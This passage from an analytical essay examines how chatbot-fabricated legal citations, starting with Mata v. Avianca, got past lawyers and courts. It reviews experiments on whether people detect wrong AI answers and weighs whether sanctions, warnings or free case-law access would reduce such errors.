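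LoDuca reviewed the brief for style, and testified that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. A language model's text will usually pass that kind of review. LoDuca also trusted Schwartz, his colleague for more than 25 years. When he saw in April that the "opinions" were incomplete, he assumed they were the best Schwartz could find in the database he had. He testified that it "never crossed my mind" that they were bogus.

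Schwartz claimed that until the May 4 order telling LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't be sanctioned, he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent several cases. Castel called this "highly dubious". By then Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had realized from the April orders that the court couldn't find the cases, and had failed to find "Varghese" and "Zicherman" himself. Castel also found it misleading for Schwartz to say that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research, because he had done almost no other research.

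Schwartz also gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. His May 25 affidavit suggested that he had asked before one of the filings and that the answer had misled him. In his June declaration, he said he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already strongly suspected the case was fake. Castel counted the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

However, Castel didn't reject Schwartz's claim that he had at first mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine. He based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz on the April affidavit and later statements. The testimony is therefore reasonable evidence of why the fakes convinced Schwartz in March, but not of what he still believed by late April. Even its account of March needs some caution, because both lawyers faced sanctions and had a reason to make the fakes sound convincing.

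### What a specialist could have noticed

Castel acknowledged that the fake opinions had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions". A reader needs specialist knowledge to notice some of their flaws, but almost none to notice others.

| Sign in the text | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff and the complaint change partway through "Varghese" | Nothing about law |
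| "Petersen" cites itself as a precedent | That a precedent is an earlier decision |
| Washington's state courts appear in a case from D.C. | Basic U.S. geography |
| Higginbotham is on an Eleventh Circuit panel | Which judges belong to which court, and that some visit |
| "Zicherman" is an Eleventh Circuit case from 2008 | The Supreme Court's 1996 decision of the same name |
| The passenger's own bankruptcy is treated as relevant | Whom the automatic stay protects |
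| "Miller" applies the Warsaw Convention to Flight 585 | That the treaty covers international flights and this one was domestic |
| A bankruptcy stay pauses the treaty's deadline | How federal courts have treated that deadline |

Most of these signs were in the opinions filed in April. The March brief quoted only excerpts, so its readers could see fewer of them. A reader new to the subject would have had no reason to question the last item in the table, but an aviation lawyer might have, because a federal appeals decision allowing such a pause would have been important news in the field.

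By April a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong without special knowledge. Castel wrote that reading only the opening passages of "Varghese" would have shown LoDuca that it was "internally inconsistent and nonsensical". Lee reports that Castel also pointed out the different fonts in the filing.

But a reader can find a fake opinion confusing without realizing it's fake. A judge who can't follow an appeals court's opinion is likely to suspect the opinion, while a person without legal training often can't follow real opinions either, and may well blame himself. In Lee's account, Schwartz, who did have legal training, agreed that the text was gibberish but said he had thought he was reading excerpts.

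### Experiments on telling right answers from wrong ones

Experiments avoid one weakness of the testimony, because their participants had no misconduct to excuse. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a chatbot's explanation if its answer is right. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. In the first of two experiments, participants read the model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities.

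The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. So the models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

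In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's median response was 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short one and 9 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

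*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can make people accept wrong answers more often. The researchers gave 308 people factual questions, chosen because fewer than half of pilot participants had answered them correctly. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

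| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed the bare answer more often when it was wrong because the questions were deliberately tricky and the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The rates are probably lower for ordinary questions, but the differences between rows are still informative. When Theta explained its answers without links, participants rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

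Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants still followed the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. All of these explanations were under 180 words, and a contradiction in a long legal opinion is probably easier to miss.

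Readers may spot a false answer more easily when they have something to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), false explanations reduced trust when people ranked several responses to the same question. Schwartz had only ChatGPT's version of the law when he was writing the brief.

### Advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

Unlike these experiments, the three in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) used legal advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people had asked online, and collected answers from lawyers and GPT-4o. The 288 participants, all in the United Kingdom, each read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

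People who didn't know who had written the advice rated the chatbot's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with new participants produced a smaller difference in the same direction, 7.08 to 6.82. Another group in the first experiment was told the source and rated the two almost equally, 7.42 for the chatbot and 7.30 for the lawyers, so knowing that a chatbot had written the advice evidently didn't put them off.

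In the third experiment, people tried to tell which answers came from the chatbot. They did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59.

These ratings measure willingness to act, not whether the advice was right. In one example, a homeowner asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The chatbot treated the refusal as evidence that the fence broke the rules and advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets national requirements, which limit its height but not its material or color, though stricter rules can apply in places such as conservation areas. Both answers cite legislation and sound sure, so a homeowner who didn't know the planning rules would have little basis for choosing between them.

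Another person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot repeated the title as though the statute were real. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section covers. He also wondered whether the father had been driving a car, since the question said he "rode" over a speed bump. An expert would probably see the lawyer's doubts as a sign of care, but a layperson could easily think they made his answer weaker.

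### Expressed doubt, warnings and links

People rely less on an answer when the chatbot expresses doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)*, people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, and "I am certain it's" 96%. But on average, 47% of the models' confidently worded answers were wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two agreed, such as "not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low. In those ratings, readers judged much better how far to trust each answer, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve. They didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted with correct ones.

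Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to look things up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

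| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version made a statistically significant difference. It brought people's accuracy almost back to the level of those who had no AI answers.

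The researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Disagreeing at random wouldn't have helped either, because the AI was right exactly half the time. The improvement probably came from people checking the answers. Participants who saw first-person doubt reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

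This suggests that a warning can help even if it doesn't single out the false answers, as long as it makes people look elsewhere. A standing disclaimer under every answer may not have the same effect, since users may soon stop noticing it. Lee reports that Schwartz's lawyer told the hearing that there had been no disclaimers and that the public needed a stronger warning. The claim that there were no disclaimers seems too broad, because Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2022 caution from OpenAI against accepting its models' output uncritically, though Schwartz may not have seen it.

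Developers may also hesitate to make chatbots express more doubt. In the medical experiment, first-person doubt lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports a similar bias against uncertain text among the people whose preferences developers use to train chatbots.

Links give the reader somewhere to check. In the experiment with Theta, links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, people who opened at least one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open links.

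All of the links in that experiment led to real and relevant pages. A fabricated citation makes an answer look sourced but gives the reader nothing that could correct it. Several participants wrote that just having sources made Theta more credible. In the medical experiment, people reported basing their answers on the linked sources about twice as often as they opened a link. One said he assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. A reader could judge a legal answer the same way, by the name of a cited case.

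Help with checking can also leave people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness (2023)*, a small study, people judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People without help were rightly less confident.

### Whether readers would check in real life

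A fair criticism of some of these results is that participants had little chance or reason to check the answers. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia experiments not to look them up, and Schneiders and colleagues asked only for ratings.

Participants in the medical experiment could use any resource they liked. Those without AI answers did their own web search for 92.9% of the questions, while those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt did so for only 19.1%. The group with AI answers still spent longer on each question, 2.13 minutes compared with 1.57.

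They had less reason to check than a litigant would. The researchers paid them $5 for about twenty minutes' work, and they faced no penalty for wrong answers. Higher stakes should lead to more checking, but they don't guarantee it. In *Mata*, Schwartz searched for "Varghese", failed to find it and still stood by it. He is also unrepresentative, because a lawyer who looks up a fake case and deletes it never appears in a sanctions order.

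The experiments could also understate how much people trust chatbots. Participants may expect a trick, and the fictional chatbots were wrong half the time. Someone whose chatbot has given good answers for months has more reason to trust it and may be less prepared for an invented case.

People who represent themselves in court have a strong reason to check a chatbot's answer but may not know how. Lou and Shin argue, without measuring it, that these people are the least equipped to detect an error and may be especially ready to believe one that agrees with a mistaken idea they already have about the law. Lou and Shin cite figures showing that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and that the same is true of about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year.

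### Readers with expertise

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public online, so they can't show how much expertise helps. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Specialists would presumably overrule the model more selectively.

Legal knowledge also varies among both experts and laypeople. *Credible, Not Always Correct (2026)* points out that non-lawyers include people who have never dealt with the law and others who have become quite skilled at representing themselves. Schwartz, a lawyer, knew how to read a case but didn't know what federal courts had decided about airline bankruptcies. Knowing that would have made "Varghese" look suspicious.

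Lawyers at large firms have missed hallucinations too. Lou and Shin cite a report of some in court filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026. Such reports don't show how often lawyers catch false citations, because the ones they catch don't reach the court.

Avianca's lawyers are the best example of informed readers in *Mata*. They had researched the treaty's deadline for their own motion, and they took two weeks to respond to the brief. Their knowledge may have made them suspicious, but the evidence they gave the court in their reply was that they had searched for the cases and couldn't find them, not that the cases read like fakes.

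## Whether the errors are hard to detect or only left unchecked

Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases by looking them up, using Westlaw, PACER and some knowledge of the subject. Courts mostly hold that anyone who files a citation could have looked it up first, and so is at fault for filing it unread. Liu and colleagues answer that many people who file papers in court have no good database to search, or don't know that chatbots invent cases, and that punishing them fixes neither problem.

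### The duty to read a case before citing it

The Second Circuit set out the courts' position in *Park v. Kim* in January 2024. Jae Lee was appealing the dismissal of her client's medical malpractice suit and had trouble finding a relevant case. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* (2024), she asked ChatGPT, which suggested *Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*. The case does not exist, and Lee cited it without reading it.

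The judges relied on Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. They held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they cite (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy). Some courts had adopted special rules on ChatGPT, but the judges wrote that such rules are "not necessary to inform a licensed attorney" that filings must be accurate (quoted by the New York State Bar Association, NYSBA 2024).

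A lookup would have exposed "Bourguignon", but a lawyer has to read a case to find that it was misrepresented. Reading takes much longer. If a lookup takes two minutes and reading an opinion takes half an hour, a lawyer can look up 20 citations in 40 minutes but needs ten hours to read the opinions.

The Seventh Circuit wrote in *Dec v. Mullin* (2026) that checking citations is "easier now than ever" because a lawyer can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. The lawyer's brief in that immigration appeal had cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) identifies her as a former chief federal immigration judge. She denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief that she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible, partly because the errors were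 few and mainly supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. They admonished her and imposed no other sanction.

If her account is right, a fake case can pass from one brief to the next, and someone who has never used a chatbot can file a brief that cites one. This supports the courts' position, since the same lookup catches the fake wherever it came from.

But the judges wrote that they were concerned with "trained lawyers", and the easy check they described requires a subscription. *Dec v. Mullin* is therefore weak evidence of what a person without a lawyer could have done.

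### People whom sanctions don't reach

Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, but Liu and colleagues argue that two things stop many of them from complying. Some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, as a Colorado appeals court observed in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024). Others know but can't properly check the cases it cites. PACER charges by the page, and commercial services can bill up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free, but its collection has gaps and it doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

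Liu and colleagues expect that if courts only raise the penalties, some pro se litigants will give up on AI, while lawyers will keep using it with better tools and training. They would rather courts add warnings and instructions to the guides they already give pro se litigants, and make all case law free to search.

Courts do seem to fine few of these people. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 American pro se litigants had received monetary sanctions since mid-2023. The figure comes from a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit cited the same database for 239 American cases involving lawyers, a figure that eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) recounted and found believable. If pro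 se litigants made up 60% of the American total, they were involved in about 360 cases at the time, and courts had fined roughly one in fifteen.

That estimate is rough, and judges can impose other penalties, such as dismissing the case. They may also go easy on people without legal training. A fine comes after the filing, which is too late to warn someone who had never heard of the problem.

The Fifth Circuit held in 2026 that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse for lawyers, "it is certainly no longer so."

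### What each check requires

How hard an error is to detect depends on the error. The table assumes that the reader has the brief and an internet connection.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Skill needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Look up the volume, reporter and page, and see which case is there | Reading a citation | Usually a free database; Westlaw or Lexis for cases with only their numbers |
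| Wrong judge or court | Compare the first page of the opinion with the brief | Very little | A free copy of the opinion |
| Wrong page | Find the cited page in a copy that marks the official page breaks | Very little | Often Westlaw, Lexis or a law library |
| Altered quotation | Search the opinion for a few words of the quotation, then compare the rest | Very little | A free copy with searchable text |
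| False holding | Read the opinion, then check whether a later court has overruled it | Legal training, or a lot of patience | A free copy for the first step; usually a paid service for the second |

The courts are right about the first row, at least for cases with an ordinary reporter citation. The second is also easy once a reader thinks of it. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half of the cases in a lawyer's brief either didn't exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit, according to Municipal Minute's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The lawyer had filed the brief in the Seventh Circuit, whose judges were very well placed to notice.

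The access argument is strongest for wrong pages, which do the least harm. False holdings do more harm, and a free database only partly helps the reader catch them, because the reader still has to understand the opinion. False holdings are also common. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. So even if everyone looked up every citation, many of the errors that courts now see would remain.

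A lookup also has to start from the citation's volume and page. Checking those shows at once that something is wrong, while a search by name can find a real case that resembles the fake. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the lawyer Steven Feldman cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at 908 F.3d 49 and 44 F. Supp. 3d 1. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, traced the first to the middle of a criminal appeal and the second to a dispute over the definition of "retail pet stores". Feldman defended the citation with a Google Scholar search for the name, which found a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. But that case has a different citation, concerns credit reporting, and doesn't mention the New York consumer law he was discussing.

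Feldman had also quoted a sentence from *Mata* that isn't in *Mata*. Failla found the sentence in a law firm's article about the case by searching Google.

### Who looked and who didn't

The *Flycatcher* case most clearly supports the courts' view. Fourteen of the 60 cases Feldman cited in his June 2025 brief didn't exist. He testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research tool vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then AI again. He suspected that the reviews had introduced the errors.

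Failla didn't believe Feldman, because his explanations kept changing and didn't fit together. She concluded that AI had generated the false cases and that he had never verified them. The three rounds are therefore poor evidence of how well AI reviews work, though programs built for such reviews also miss some errors and raise false alarms. By his own account, Feldman never checked the citations himself.

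Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days after the brief was filed. He had found at least 13 nonexistent cases, and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted.

Feldman blamed the cost of Westlaw and wrote that not everyone has access to such "walled gardens". Failla agreed that this was technically true. But Feldman had testified that he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association's law library and hadn't had time to go. Because of his conduct, she entered a default judgment against his client.

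Other cases show that a fake can get past several trained readers. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the government's lawyers didn't report the errors, and the judges wrote that this also gave them pause. The lawyers presumably had a subscription to a legal database, but they had little reason to check an undisputed legal standard. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court didn't create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. It contrasts *Dec* with an April 2026 bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, in which opposing counsel did notice the fakes.

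In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited fake cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) lists four in the city's filings and two in one of Withers's. Judge Sharion Aycock found them when her court couldn't locate the cases. All four lawyers told her they had learned of the fakes from her order, so neither side had caught its own errors or the other's.

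Their explanations had little to do with access. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, worked at a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output. She had used software that, by her first account, wasn't built for Mississippi law. Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, said she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock didn't believe her. The two local lawyers had let their names go on filings they hadn't checked. Aycock fined all four, removed them from the case and barred Williams and Wilson from her district for two years.

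Two months after apologizing to Aycock in person, Wilson filed papers with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. By then she certainly knew about the problem. The National Law Review describes a similar New York case on a larger scale, in which false citations continued after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting further motions. Some appeared in the brief opposing the next round of sanctions. The court then awarded $85,056 in fees and costs.

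These lawyers had been warned and could have checked, so their cases count against the idea that lack of access explains most errors by lawyers, and against the idea that sanctions reliably make people check. But the sample is skewed, because a lawyer who started checking after a warning wouldn't appear in a second sanctions order.

Resources don't predict who catches a fake citation, either. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an incarcerated plaintiff accused the former head of Alabama's prisons of citing invented authorities. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama records that three of the defendant's lawyers confirmed the accusation.

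### False citations in judges' own orders

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors in them. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review.

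In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and a state judge had signed it. Demir notes that judges' orders are still among the documented examples in 2026.

Federal judges have commercial databases and trained staff, so lack of access can't explain their errors. An error in a judge's order is more dangerous than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the order and other lawyers may cite it. In the two federal cases, the lawyers had a strong reason to read the orders closely, because the judges had ruled at least partly against their clients.

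### What the count of court matters measures

When the Second Circuit decided *Park v. Kim*, the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote that it was the 13th such case he had seen in a year (quoted in Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases*, 2024). Charlotin's database now holds about 2,200. Demir gives 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, found 2,184 on October 12, including 1,492 from the United States. The counts may differ only because they were made at different times.

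Pro se litigants, who represent themselves, account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison (2025) quotes. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, a news summary, puts their share at over 60%. Liu and colleagues report that their share has risen every year.

Those figures are often taken as a measure of how unreliable chatbots are, but they depend on much else. The expected number of cases is roughly

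$$C = F \times a \times e \times m \times d$$

Here $F$ is the number of filings, $a$ the share written with AI, $e$ the share of those drafts that contain a false citation, $m$ the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and $d$ the share of the remaining errors that are discovered, discussed in a court decision and recorded in the database. Only $e$ depends mainly on the model. If chatbot use and the share of errors caught both double, the count quadruples even though the models are no worse.

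According to TheNote's summary, recorded American errors rose about tenfold, from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best GPT-4o model had at least one false citation in about 22% of hypothetical 20-citation briefs, and GPT-5.1 in about 74%. Even if everyone had switched from the first model to the second, that would explain little more than a tripling, and GPT-5.1 came out only in November 2025. Most of the increase must therefore come from wider use, less checking or more errors being caught, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

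Courts are probably finding more fake citations, since those that have found one tend to look for more. In December 2025, nine days after Aycock ordered the *Withers* lawyers to explain their citations, her court sanctioned lawyers in two other cases. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin as saying that the database tracks decisions, not the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations, so it leaves out any fake that nobody notices.

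The cause of an error in the database is also sometimes uncertain. One Israeli entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists the AI tool as "Implied", meaning that the use of AI was inferred. *Dec v. Mullin* shows that such an inference can be doubtful. Coding errors seem to be a smaller problem. For Stanford CIS (2025), Pfefferkorn downloaded 117 American cases involving lawyers or their staff and removed three, two because the filers were actually pro se and one because it was a duplicate.

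One group can account for most of the cases without having a higher error rate. Most filings by both pro se litigants and lawyers could be free of false citations. Comparing the two groups' error rates would require knowing how many documents each files with AI, and nobody seems to have counted.

### Free case law in Canada

Canada offers a partial test of the access argument. CanLII, a nonprofit run by the country's law societies, publishes judgments from all Canadian courts for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that told a self-represented party that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume this, because no single free service covers all American case law.

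Yet false citations appear in Canada too. Law360 Canada reports 111 decisions between early 2024 and March 10, 2026 in which a party submitted fictitious cases. Self-represented litigants were responsible in 87 of them, or 78.4%. The courts identified 211 fictitious citations, but in 54 decisions they didn't say which citations were fake, so the real number is probably higher.

The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, so at Canada's rate per person it would have roughly 900 decisions. The American total in early 2026 was also in the hundreds, so free access evidently hasn't made these cases rare in Canada. The comparison doesn't rule out that it prevented many, because the two counts use different methods and the countries differ in how often people sue. CanLII also makes fakes easier for courts to discover, which would raise Canada's count even if fewer people filed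 them.

The Canadian figures suggest that a free database isn't enough by itself. A person who believes a chatbot has already looked up the cases has no reason to search for them, however easy the search is. Even a failed search may not be enough, since Schwartz couldn't find "Varghese" and cited it anyway.

For lawyers, the evidence mostly supports the courts, since the lawyers in *Flycatcher* and *Withers* could have checked and didn't. For pro se litigants, the evidence supports Liu and colleagues' point about awareness more than their point about access, at least for fabricated citations. Access and skill matter more for false holdings, because a person can find the right opinion and still not see that the chatbot misstated the holding.

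### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would be an audit of ordinary filings. Researchers could draw a random sample from several courts, check every citation, and record who filed each document and whether the other side or the judge noticed any errors. This would show what share of fakes go undiscovered, which no list of court decisions can provide. If opponents and judges caught nearly all fabricated cases but few false holdings, the courts would be right about fabricated cases but too optimistic about false holdings.

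An experiment could separate ignorance from lack of access. A court could randomly assign pro se litigants to receive a one-page warning that chatbots invent cases, free use of a commercial database, both, or only the usual guide. If the warning alone removed most fabricated citations, ignorance was the main obstacle. If only the database did, Liu and colleagues' access argument would be much stronger. If neither made much difference, people were leaving citations unchecked for some other reason, such as lack of time.

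A smaller study could measure skill directly. Laypeople and lawyers would have an hour to check the same set of real, fabricated and misrepresented cases, using either free tools or Westlaw. If the courts are right, both groups should find nearly all the fabricated cases with free tools. If laypeople did much worse than lawyers on the misrepresented cases, even with Westlaw, then better databases alone can't protect people who represent themselves.
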